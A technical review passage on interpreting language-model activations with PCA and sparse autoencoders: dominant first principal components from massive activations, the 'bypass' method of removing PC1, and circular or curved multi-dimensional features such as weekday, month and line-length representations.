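Wang and colleagues found that the freedom to leave the subspace causes a problem when training begins with many active latents and gradually reduces the number. The latents drifted out of the active subspace before the sparsity took effect, and the initialisation no longer helped. For these schedules, Wang and colleagues recommend reducing the dimensions with PCA until the number of active latents reaches its target. The projection can then be multiplied into the SAE's weights, and training continues on the full activations.

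## Removing a dominant first component before learning the dictionary

Whitening rescales every direction, whereas Delisle and Tan propose correcting only for the first principal component (PC1). They subtract PC1 from the activations, train the dictionary on what remains, and add PC1 back to the reconstruction. They argue that PC1 often accounts for so much of the variance that it distorts both the usual reconstruction score and the usual ranking of latents by importance. In the middle layers of the ten language models they tested, PC1's share of the variance ranged from 70 per cent in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

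### Massive activations and attention sinks

PC1 dominates because a few activation values are extremely large. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a "massive activation" as a single coordinate of an activation vector whose absolute value exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, a short text produced at most four massive activations among about 40,000 values. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. They always appeared in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

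These values barely depend on the text, but the model fails without them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero in LLaMA2-13B, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 4.88 to 5,729 on Wikipedia text. Setting them to their average values instead left perplexity at 4.88. The massive activations therefore work like constants that the model stores on a few unimportant tokens.

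One use of these huge values is to create attention sinks, tokens that attract much of the attention from other tokens whatever the sink tokens mean. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early layers write the huge values, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and late layers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. Before each attention step, the model rescales every vector to a fixed length. A vector with a few huge coordinates comes out almost the same every time, which gives the attention heads a fixed target. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, describe attending to that target as a way for a head to do almost nothing.

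However, attention sinks don't require massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained language models with an additional normalisation step, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the share of attention heads with sinks hardly changed. Researchers still disagree about what triggers massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to a single input coordinate, and reports that an assumption behind an earlier explanation held in only one of six models.

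A few such tokens are enough to dominate the covariance, whatever triggers them. Suppose the activations normally have a total variance of 1, and 1 per cent of tokens have an additional component of length 100 along a fixed direction $v$. That component has a variance of $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 100^2 = 99$, so $v$ holds about 99 per cent of the total. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general bound for activations before centring. If one token has squared length $M$ and the others together have squared length $R$, the leading direction accounts for at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total squared length.

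The first component's dominance comes from training and varies with depth. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 explained 10 per cent of the variance after the first layer, 93 per cent after the fourth, and 6 per cent after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, it never explained much more than 5 per cent.

Leaving out the first token shrinks the dominant first component in only some models. It reduced PC1's share from 97 per cent to 4 per cent in GPT-2 and to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-1.4B the share stayed at 92 per cent, and in Qwen-2.5-7B at 99.7 per cent, because other tokens also have massive activations.

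### The dominance factor

A dominant PC1 makes reconstructions look better than they are. Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance. The reconstruction error has one part along PC1 and another perpendicular to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up. Dividing by the total variance gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

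Here $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}$ is the squared error along PC1 divided by the variance along PC1, and content FVU is the same ratio for all the other directions together. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3 per cent of the total error lying along it. Dropping the first term leaves

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1},$$

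which they call the dominance factor.

In GPT-2, $w_1$ is 0.9685 on the test data, so a reconstruction that copied only PC1 would explain 96.85 per cent of the variance. The factor is 31.7, and the SAE's total FVU of 0.44 per cent corresponds to a content FVU of 14 per cent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the factor is about 890, and a total FVU of 0.037 per cent corresponds to a content FVU of 33 per cent.

Many published dictionaries avoid most of this problem through their preprocessing. Delisle and Tan computed the ratio of content FVU to total FVU for several collections of released SAEs. The median was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but 2.1 for the newer Gemma Scope 2. OpenAI's SAEs, for example, rescale each activation to the same length before encoding it. The same dictionary has a ratio of 1.03 on the rescaled activations but 10.9 in the original units.

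Qwen Scope, a collection of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, excludes unusually long activations from training. Its median ratio was 98.8 when Delisle and Tan tested it on all tokens, and about 1.03 in most cases when they excluded such activations from the test too. However, a dictionary trained without those tokens reconstructs them very badly. When Delisle and Tan trained their own GPT-2 SAE this way, its error on all tokens was 3.5 times the total variance, which is worse than always predicting the mean.

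### How a TopK SAE divides PC1 among several latents

The second distortion concerns which latents look important. Suppose an activation consists only of PC1, so that $x = a v$ with $a > 0$, and let $e$ be any unit vector perpendicular to $v$. One latent pointing along $v$ can reconstruct $x$ exactly. So can two latents with the decoder directions

$$d_+ = \frac{v + e}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad d_- = \frac{v - e}{\sqrt{2}},$$

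if each has strength $a/\sqrt{2}$. The two contributions are $\tfrac{a}{2}(v + e)$ and $\tfrac{a}{2}(v - e)$. Their sum is $a v$, because the parts along $e$ cancel.

The TopK rule limits how many latents are active but not how strongly they activate. With 64 latents available, the pair fits the limit as well as the single latent does. Training does not favour any particular $e$, so another run may use a different direction $e'$. If $e'$ is perpendicular to $e$, the cosine similarity between $(v+e)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(v+e')/\sqrt{2}$ is 0.5. Delisle and Tan treat a latent as shared between two runs only if its best match has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, so neither latent in the first run's pair would have a match in the second run's pair.

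Ablating one of these arbitrary latents makes it look very important. Removing $d_-$ leaves $\tfrac{a}{2}(v + e)$, which loses half of PC1 and adds an error of size $a/2$ along $e$. On a token where $a$ is 3,000, the error is 1,500 in a direction where ordinary activations may vary by only a few units. Removing both latents would lose all of PC1 but cause no error along $e$. A large ablation score can therefore reflect a cancellation that the SAE introduced, even if the language model makes no special use of the latent's direction.

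An L1 penalty breaks the tie in favour of the single aligned latent, because its strength is $a$, while the strengths of the pair add up to $2a/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41a$. The same effect favoured the true feature directions in the earlier two-feature example.

Delisle and Tan found the predicted pattern in trained SAEs. They measured each latent's PC1 alignment, the squared cosine between its decoder direction and PC1. Latents with alignment below 0.01 recurred in other runs at the normal rate for the dictionary. Each model had between 38 and 106 latents with intermediate alignment, which they call tiles. At most 2.6 per cent of these recurred. The rare latents with alignment above 0.6 recurred every time.

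They also tested the cancellation directly by removing only the part of each top-ranked latent's contribution that was perpendicular to PC1. This left the reconstruction of PC1 intact but did 88 to 100 per cent as much damage as removing the whole latent in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models.

The two-latent argument is exact only for activations that contain only PC1, and some results suggest that real tiles represent more than PC1. When Delisle and Tan initialised one GPT-2 latent exactly along PC1, the typical number of tiles fell from 65 to one, but content FVU worsened from 14.9 to 16.5 per cent. The number of live latents also fell by about a quarter, which may partly explain the higher FVU.

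The L1 penalty didn't work quite as the argument predicts, either. Adding it to TopK training on GPT-2 raised the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred across runs from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. But the penalty did not replace the tiles with one aligned latent. The number of latents with intermediate alignment rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73 per cent of the top 50, although different runs now found similar ones. The preference for a single aligned latent therefore can't be the whole explanation for why the penalty makes the solution more reproducible.

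### Training on activations without PC1

Researchers were removing leading components long before SAEs. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) improved several sets of word embeddings, which give each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, by subtracting the mean and then projecting out the top components, about one for every 100 dimensions. Ordinary dimension reduction instead discards the weakest components. The top two components of these embeddings mainly encoded how common a word was. Removing the top components improved the agreement between vector similarities and human judgements of word similarity by 2.3 per cent on average, but improved results on analogy tasks by only 0.4 per cent.

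Mu and Viswanath could discard the components permanently because they only needed to compare words or train new classifiers on them. A language model's later layers still need PC1. When Delisle and Tan fixed its coefficient at the average value, the prediction loss of GPT-2 rose from 3.93 to 4.73, and that of Qwen-2.5-7B from 2.58 to 8.44. Their method, which they call bypass, therefore keeps PC1 in the output:

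1. Compute the mean $\mu$ of the activations and the unit vector $v$ along PC1.
2. Remove PC1 from each centred activation, giving $r = (x - \mu) - v v^\top (x - \mu)$.
3. Train an ordinary TopK SAE to reconstruct $r$.
4. Add the mean and the original PC1 component to the SAE's output before passing it to the language model.

They tested this on GPT-2, four Pythia models, two Llama models, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Gemma models, usually with five random seeds for each kind of SAE but fewer in some experiments on the larger models. They ranked latents by how much the prediction loss rose when they set each one to zero in the reconstruction, and measured what percentage of the top 50 had a match in another run. The table shows the results for six of the models, both for this method and for a simpler repair that only filters the ranking. FVU is in per cent.

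| Model | PC1's share of variance (%) | Top-50 sharing, standard (%) | Top-50 sharing, PC1 removed (%) | Top-50 sharing, filtered ranking (%) | Content FVU, standard | Content FVU, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9 | 5.5 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2 | 6.0 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 22.7 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 39.5 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 25.5 | 24.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 6.0 | 99.5 | 95.0 | 33.0 | 21.8 |
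| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6 | 87.0 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 20.8 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 92.0 | 21.7 | 21.5 |

In seven of the ten models, the most important latents under the standard ranking recurred less often than the average latent, which Delisle and Tan call an inversion. Removing PC1 raised top-50 sharing in these models from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. The Gemma models had no inversion, and neither did the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds only 11 per cent of the variance and sharing was already 96 per cent. An analyst can therefore check $w_1$ first and keep PC1 if its share of the variance is small.

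Removing one component is usually enough. In a smaller experiment on Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised sharing from 4 to 86 per cent, while removing the top 50 components raised it to 84 per cent. Mu and Viswanath's rule of thumb would have meant removing seven or eight.

The improvement in reconstruction is much smaller. Content FVU fell by 33.9 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B but only by 0.8 to 4.9 per cent in the other models measured. Part of that gain comes from PC1's own coefficient, which the method adds to the 64 active latents. When Delisle and Tan used 63 active latents to compensate, 68 to 80 per cent of the improvement remained in three models, and 99.4 per cent in Qwen.

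The rest of the gain probably comes from freeing latents for other uses. On tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions related to PC1. Even on ordinary tokens, about 27 of the 64 had such directions in Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with about three in GPT-2. This difference may be why Qwen gained so much more.

Removing PC1 does little to make the dictionary as a whole more reproducible. The proportion of all live latents that recur stays between 44 and 68 per cent, and in GPT-2 it falls slightly, from 46.6 to 44.3 per cent. Tiles make up only about 1 per cent of live latents, so they can't be the main reason that dictionaries differ from run to run.

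### Filtering the ranking of an existing dictionary

Someone who already has a dictionary can avoid retraining it by using Delisle and Tan's simpler fix, which excludes from the ranking every latent with a PC1 alignment of at least 0.01. This removes 0.7 to 3.9 per cent of live latents. The 50 most important remaining latents recur in 77.5 to 96 per cent of cases, about as often as with retraining. Reconstruction stays the same because the dictionary does not change.

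The threshold is low, since an alignment of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees from PC1. In the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, about 2.4 per cent of random directions would exceed it, so chance could account for more than half of the 3.9 per cent that the filter removed there. In models with thousands of dimensions, hardly any random direction would exceed it.

Delisle and Tan tested whether the corrected rankings select more useful latents by trying to change a model's choice between "is" and "are". They built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They chose five latents from each ranking's top 50, then edited the activations for one prompt by giving these latents the strengths they had for the other. An edit succeeded if it switched the preferred verb and a control edit did not. The control copied the strengths from a prompt in which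 a different noun had changed number.

With the standard ranking, the success rate was zero in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, no better than with five random latents. The filtered ranking achieved 9.0, 31.9 and 4.2 per cent, and SAEs trained without PC1 achieved 7.1, 37.5 and 2.0 per cent. Doubling the size of the edit raised the filtered ranking's success rates to between 47 and 73 per cent, while the standard ranking stayed at or near zero. In Gemma-2-2B, all three rankings succeeded in 64 to 65 per cent of cases, as expected in a model without the inversion. None of them worked in Pythia-160M.

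The filtered and standard rankings use the same dictionary, so the latents that could change the verb were already in it, but the standard ranking did not identify them. This is good evidence against ranking latents by zero ablation without checking their PC1 alignment, but only weak evidence for retraining the dictionary. For most of these models, filtering gives nearly all of the benefit, and retraining greatly improves reconstruction only for Qwen-2.5-7B.

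### Results that depend on the measurement

The inversion depends partly on how the analyst ablates a latent. Setting a latent to zero is a drastic change if it normally has nearly the same large value on every token with massive activations. Delisle and Tan also tried replacing each nonzero value with another nonzero value of the same latent, drawn at random. In GPT-2, the standard SAE's top 50 then recurred in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 85 per cent after PC1 removal, so removing PC1 made little difference. In Pythia-1.4B, removing PC1 still raised the figure from 27.5 to 95.5 per cent.

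Ignoring the first position when calculating the loss had a similar effect. It raised the standard GPT-2 ranking's sharing from 5.5 to 70 per cent without any retraining.

Delisle and Tan tested sparse probing by training classifiers on 20 selected latents for four text-classification tasks. Removing PC1 changed the average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. One reason is that PC1 contains little information about these labels. In GPT-2, probes on the full activations reached 80.0 per cent accuracy with or without PC1, while a probe on PC1 alone reached only 38 per cent. A method that selects latents by their relation to a label will also tend to ignore tiles.

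Removing PC1 had mixed effects on automated interpretability scores. One language model wrote a description of each latent, and another used the description to predict where the latent would be active. The score is the probability that the second model ranks a text that activates the latent above one that doesn't, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the 100 top-ranked latents in Pythia-1.4B, removing PC1 raised the score from 0.55 to 0.73, and scores also rose in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two other Pythia models. But they fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B.

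The drop in Llama may be due more to the test than to the latents. Llama's tiles are active almost exclusively on the first token, and "active at the start of the text" is an easy description to write and check. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a latent is a meaningful part of the model's computation.

The method also helped little in DINOv2, a vision transformer in which PC1 accounts for 96 per cent of the variance across image patches. Removing PC1 reduced content FVU only from 34.3 to 33.3 per cent, and the share of all latents that recurred fell from 29 to 17 per cent. Delisle and Tan did not rank these latents by importance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the top 50 would have improved as they did in language models.

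### Whitening compared with PC1 removal

On Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening and PC1 removal reduced content FVU by similar amounts, but whitening more than doubled the total error. About three quarters of whitening's error lay along PC1, which PC1 removal copies exactly. This error did little harm to the language model's predictions. The prediction loss was 2.465 with either method and 2.505 with a standard SAE.

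The constant $\varepsilon$, which keeps whitening from dividing by very small variances, helps explain the similarity. Delisle and Tan set it to 0.0001 times the variance of PC1. The other 3,583 directions in Qwen together hold only about 0.12 per cent of the total variance, so at most 12 of them can have a variance above $\varepsilon$. For almost all the others, $\varepsilon$ determines the divisor, so whitening multiplies them by nearly the same number. In this experiment, whitening mostly shrank PC1 relative to the other directions, which is close to what removing PC1 does. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether equalising the remaining directions helps.

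In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, the content FVU of whitening and PC1 removal differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. In Gemma-2-2B, whitening was slightly worse than a standard SAE and PC1 removal was slightly better. Prediction loss was lower with PC1 removal in all three models. PC1 removal is therefore the better choice for reconstruction when one component dominates, but Delisle and Tan did not compare the methods on sparse probing, where the case for whitening is strongest.

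### Dense latents as features

A different objection is that a direction can be active almost everywhere and still represent something. Many SAEs contain dense latents, which are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, and some researchers have tried to remove them with extra penalties. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that trying to remove them is a mistake.

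Their main experiment used layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, which learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the dense ones reappeared. Dense latents therefore reflect something in the activations and are not just an accident of training. This result alone doesn't show that each one is a feature, since an SAE could also represent a dense subspace with arbitrary directions.

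The stronger evidence is about what particular dense latents do. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, some make the model more likely to predict tokens beginning with a certain letter, and some affect how uncertain its prediction is. Ablating one of these uncertainty latents changed the uncertainty far more than ablating random latents did. Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent both directions along a line.

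One such pair consistently reconstructs most of PC1, but Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could not easily interpret it. They explain fewer than half of the dense latents and say some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Most of their interpretations come from Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant and the importance ranking works normally. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for that model likewise contain two latents closely aligned with PC1, and both recur in every run. Gemma's reproducible pair is therefore weak evidence that the irreproducible tiles in GPT-2 or Qwen are features.

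The two papers are largely compatible, because Delisle and Tan's method preserves PC1 exactly rather than treating it as noise, and gives it its own coefficient that an analyst can study separately. But calling everything else "content" risks suggesting that PC1 carries no information. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear regression on the full activation explained 55 per cent of the variation in how unexpected the next token was, while a regression on the activation without PC1 explained only 19 per cent. An analyst looking for that information in the dictionary alone would miss much of it.

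## Using PCA on groups of latents to find multi-dimensional features

Some features may fill a plane or follow a curve through several dimensions. An SAE usually spreads such a feature over several latents, so no single latent shows the whole feature. These features are the reason to run PCA after dictionary learning. The dictionary separates a feature from everything else in the activation, and PCA then shows how many dimensions its latents occupy together and what shape the data form in those dimensions.

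### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a network represents the day of the week as one of seven equally spaced points on a unit circle,

$$x_k = \big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\big), \qquad k = 0, \dots, 6,$$

with $k = 0$ for Monday. If all days are equally common, the mean is zero and the covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{7}\sum_k x_k x_k^\top = \tfrac{1}{2} I.$$

Every direction in the plane has a variance of one half, so PCA can find the plane within a larger activation space, but the data do not determine any axes inside it. In practice, the axes depend on accidents of sampling. If Monday appears twice as often as each other day, the variance is 0.547 along Monday's direction and 0.438 at right angles to it, so PC1 points at Monday. With extra Thursdays, it would point at Thursday. Calling PC1 "the Monday direction" would therefore describe the sample rather than the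 network. A single coordinate doesn't identify the day either, since Tuesday and Sunday both have a value of 0.623 along Monday's axis. For these reasons, the analyst should name only the plane.

A dictionary can reconstruct the same data with seven latents, one pointing at each day, and only one has to be active at a time. Three latents could also reach every point in the plane, but most days would then need two at once, so sparsity favours the seven. Each of the seven is easy to name, but the order of the days appears in the angles between their decoder directions, not in the individual names. The cosine similarity is 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart.

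### Irreducible features

To say when a feature really needs several dimensions, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define what it would mean to split it up. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a vector $f$ to each input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes divides $f$ into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of two conditions:

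- The parts are statistically independent, in which case the feature is separable. Latitude and longitude might be an example, since they occur together but describe different things.
- The distribution is a mixture of two pieces that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions. A set of dog breeds, each with its own perpendicular direction, would be a mixture.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either.

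Real activations rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace them with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations,

$$S(f) = \min I(a; b),$$

where mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other. A low value means that the feature splits into nearly independent parts. The mixture index is the largest share of the data that fits inside a thin strip,

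$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\Big(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\Big),$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$. A high value suggests that many of the points really belong to something with fewer dimensions. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

The scores are less strict than the definition. Under the literal definition, seven isolated points, such as the days of the week, are a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the distribution. Whether the days count as irreducible therefore depends partly on whether the network also uses the space between the points.

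### The search procedure

Engels and colleagues search for such features in four steps.

1. They cluster the latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.
2. For one cluster at a time, they run activations through the SAE and set every latent outside the cluster to zero. The decoder then reconstructs only what the cluster represents. They skip activations for which no latent in the cluster is active.
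3. They apply PCA to these partial reconstructions.
4. They inspect plots of the leading components, or compute the two scores for each plane formed by neighbouring components and average them.

Clustering by similarity relies on latents behaving as they do in the seven-day example, where sparsity favours many latents spread around the plane over a few that must be combined. Neighbouring latents then have similar directions, which links them into a chain. Neighbours in the example have a similarity of 0.62, so a cut-off of 0.5 would keep all seven latents in one cluster, but a cut-off of 0.65 would separate them. When Engels and colleagues varied the threshold on a real dictionary, they likewise found that the days formed their own cluster only in a middle range, with everything merging at lower thresholds and every latent separate at higher ones.

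They first tested the method on artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes. The clusters matched the two planes, and the partial reconstructions recovered both circles almost exactly. In a simpler test with one circle and ten latents, the latents spread out around the circle with no preferred positions.

### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues divided about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. Three of the clusters contained circles, for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each in the correct order. The circles were usually clearest in PC2 and PC3. PC1 measured how strongly the feature was present. This strength sets the radius of the circle, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

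The dictionary for Mistral 7B had 65,536 latents at layer 8. Linking each latent to its two nearest neighbours and removing links with a similarity below 0.5 left about 2,700 clusters. Days and months again formed circles. Tokens for the weekend fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January.

Another experiment supports the idea that the network uses the space between the days, so the circle looks more like a continuous representation of time than a set of seven labels. In Mistral's layer 30, phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" shifted the representation towards Monday, and "very late" shifted it towards Wednesday.

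### How PCA plots can mislead

Engels and colleagues inspected about 500 of the GPT-2 clusters and 2,000 of the Mistral clusters by eye, and their figures show the components in which a circle is clearest. With so many plots, some are bound to look interesting by chance. The order of the labels helps guard against this. Twelve months placed around a circle at random would fall in calendar order, in either direction, about once in 20 million tries. For seven days, the chance would be one in 360, so their order is much less reassuring after thousands of plots.

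The two scores provide a check that doesn't rely on visual judgement. Among the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. But a slightly different way of combining the same scores moved the months cluster to 105th. Engels and colleagues also found few other features they could interpret, and could not tell whether the clustering had missed them, they had failed to recognise them, or such features are rare.

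The choice of cluster also limits what a plot can show. Step 3 applies PCA only to what the chosen latents reconstruct, so if the cluster omits half the days, the plot may show an arc instead of a circle. If the cluster includes unrelated latents, their variance may determine the leading components.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a subtler problem caused by curvature. If the similarity between two items depends only on how far apart they are around a ring, the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix are sines and cosines, however similarity varies with distance. If similarity falls off smoothly with distance, the two leading components after centring will normally trace a circle. Later components oscillate faster and appear as ripples. A circle in a PCA plot is therefore good evidence that neighbouring months have similar activations, but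 weak evidence that the network calculates with angles. Extra components need not mean extra variables, because a curve described by one number can bend through many dimensions.

### Testing the circles with calendar arithmetic

Engels and colleagues tested whether language models use the circles by giving them 49 weekday problems, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 month problems, such as "Four months from January is".

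| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would get about 7 of the day problems and 12 of the month problems right, so GPT-2 can't do the arithmetic even though it has circles for days and months.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues intervened on the token that names the starting day or month. They took the top five principal components of the activations at that token and fitted a linear map from these to positions on a unit circle. They then moved the activation to the position of a different day or month and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. If the model uses the circle to determine the starting day or month, its answer should change to match the new one.

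In the early layers, this intervention worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five components. That comparison is not quite fair, because the five-component version left the rest of the activation unchanged, so information about the original day could still reach later layers. Still, the result shows that a two-dimensional circle can carry most of the information the model needs about the starting day.

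The first version of this test used PCA on the arithmetic prompts themselves to find the circle. Engels and colleagues also ran the test with the plane from their SAE cluster, fitting only the circle's position within it. They subtracted the model's score (logit) for the new answer from its score for the original answer, so a negative difference means the new answer scored higher. In layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference was −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with the plane fitted to the prompts, which correspond to typical odds of about 7 to 1 and 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer.

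Of the two layer-8 planes, the one fitted to the prompts stopped working when applied at layer 6 (0.03), but the SAE plane still gave −2.32. This suggests that the plane found by clustering is less specific to one set of activations, although the comparison covers only one task in one model.

They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

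Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, repeated the calendar tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen 2.5 7B, which solved 95, 85 and 70 per cent of the month problems. Changing the representation of the starting month in roughly the first two thirds of the layers shifted the models' preferences. In the last third, only interventions on the final token, where the model forms its answer, worked. Haim and McNamee moved activations by the full difference between two months' averages, so their experiment confirms where the information is but does not test the circular representation.

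None of these interventions shows how the model adds the interval to the starting month. Engels and colleagues found another circle representing the answer in Mistral's late layers and suggested that the model might calculate by combining angles. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses a different method. It first adds ordinary numbers, so "six months after August" becomes 6 + 8 = 14, and later converts 14 into February.

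Feucht and colleagues' main evidence comes from swapping parts of activations between prompts. They trained a search procedure to find small subspaces whose contents determine the answer. Around layer 18, copying the relevant part of "6+8=" into a month problem made the model answer "February". The reverse swap made an addition prompt produce 14, or sometimes 114, in more than 60 per cent of cases. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both correspond to September, so the model had not yet reduced them to a position in the year. They also repeated the circular probe from the earlier work. The probe found the circle at the input month across layers, but did not reliably find one for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

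This finding fits the earlier interventions. The model can get the starting month from the input circle even if it doesn't do the addition on that circle. PCA had identified a representation that the model uses, but its shape suggested the wrong algorithm for Llama 3.1 8B.

### How a language model tracks line length

Gurnee and colleagues went further in connecting a curved representation to a mechanism by studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the usual width, and work out whether the next word will fit.

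The analysis started from a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on several layers at once, with 10 million latents. Ten of these latents were active over overlapping ranges of the character count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, and the ranges widened as the count increased. Usually two were active at a time, which suggested that the latents were approximating a continuous curve.

Gurnee and colleagues then used PCA, but differently from Engels and colleagues. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95 per cent of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve in the space spanned by these components. A reconstruction from the ten latents followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the decoder directions. The latents thus gave a sparse approximation of the curve, and PCA gave a low-dimensional space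 in which to study and change it.

Linear regression alone would not have revealed this structure. A single direction can predict the count accurately even when the averages follow a curve, so the $R^2$ of 0.985 from regressing the count on the activations does not show that the count lies along one direction.

Gurnee and colleagues ran two causal tests. First, removing the subspace spanned by the leading components in an early layer greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. Second, they took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

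They warn that a subspace found by PCA may not belong to only one feature, since other features may overlap with it in superposition. They think this is less of a problem here because the model represents the count on almost every token.

The geometry also helped explain how the model uses the count. Some attention heads compare the current count with the width of previous lines. In the residual stream, the directions for matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one such head transforms them, the similarity peaks at almost 1 where the count is slightly smaller than the width, so the head responds when the line is nearly full. A linear map can produce this offset by rotating a curve in several dimensions, but in one dimension it could only stretch or reverse the scale.

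Latents could also describe this computation, but only through many separate interactions, a burden that Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". They still found the dictionary useful. They had first tried to find the mechanism with probes and interventions alone and made little progress, partly because they did not know which quantities to look for. They learned from the latents to look for the character count and the line width.

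Dictionaries of three different sizes divided the count into similar ranges, whereas the latents for the artificial circle had no preferred positions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the ranges develop from a fixed point, the start of the line, and a circle has no such point. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found similar hill-shaped responses to position in openly available models, and reported that automatic descriptions of latents often missed their role in counting.

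### How SAEs divide up curved features

In the line-length study, one family of latents approximated the curve well. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the fit is usually less neat. They use "concept manifold" to mean a curved, low-dimensional shape formed by the activations for different values of a concept, such as temperature or colour. They model an activation as a sum of points from several manifolds, just as the simpler linear account treats it as a sum of directions.

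They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the manifold, and the same latents are active at every point. A circle would need about two.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own region, and few are active together. The seven day latents in the earlier example do this perfectly.
- In dilution, many overlapping latents are active in each region, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

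In artificial data with known manifolds, TopK SAEs shattered the manifolds when very few latents were active, came closest to capturing them at intermediate numbers, and diluted them when the number was highest.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. PCA on activations from prompts about a single concept showed smooth shapes, including a circle for days, a line for temperature and a helix for years. When they reconstructed these shapes by adding SAE latents one at a time, accuracy levelled off only once they had used many more latents than the shape had dimensions. They conclude that current SAEs mostly dilute manifolds. Among the latents for years, many responded to the final digit, becoming active once every ten years, while others indicated the decade.

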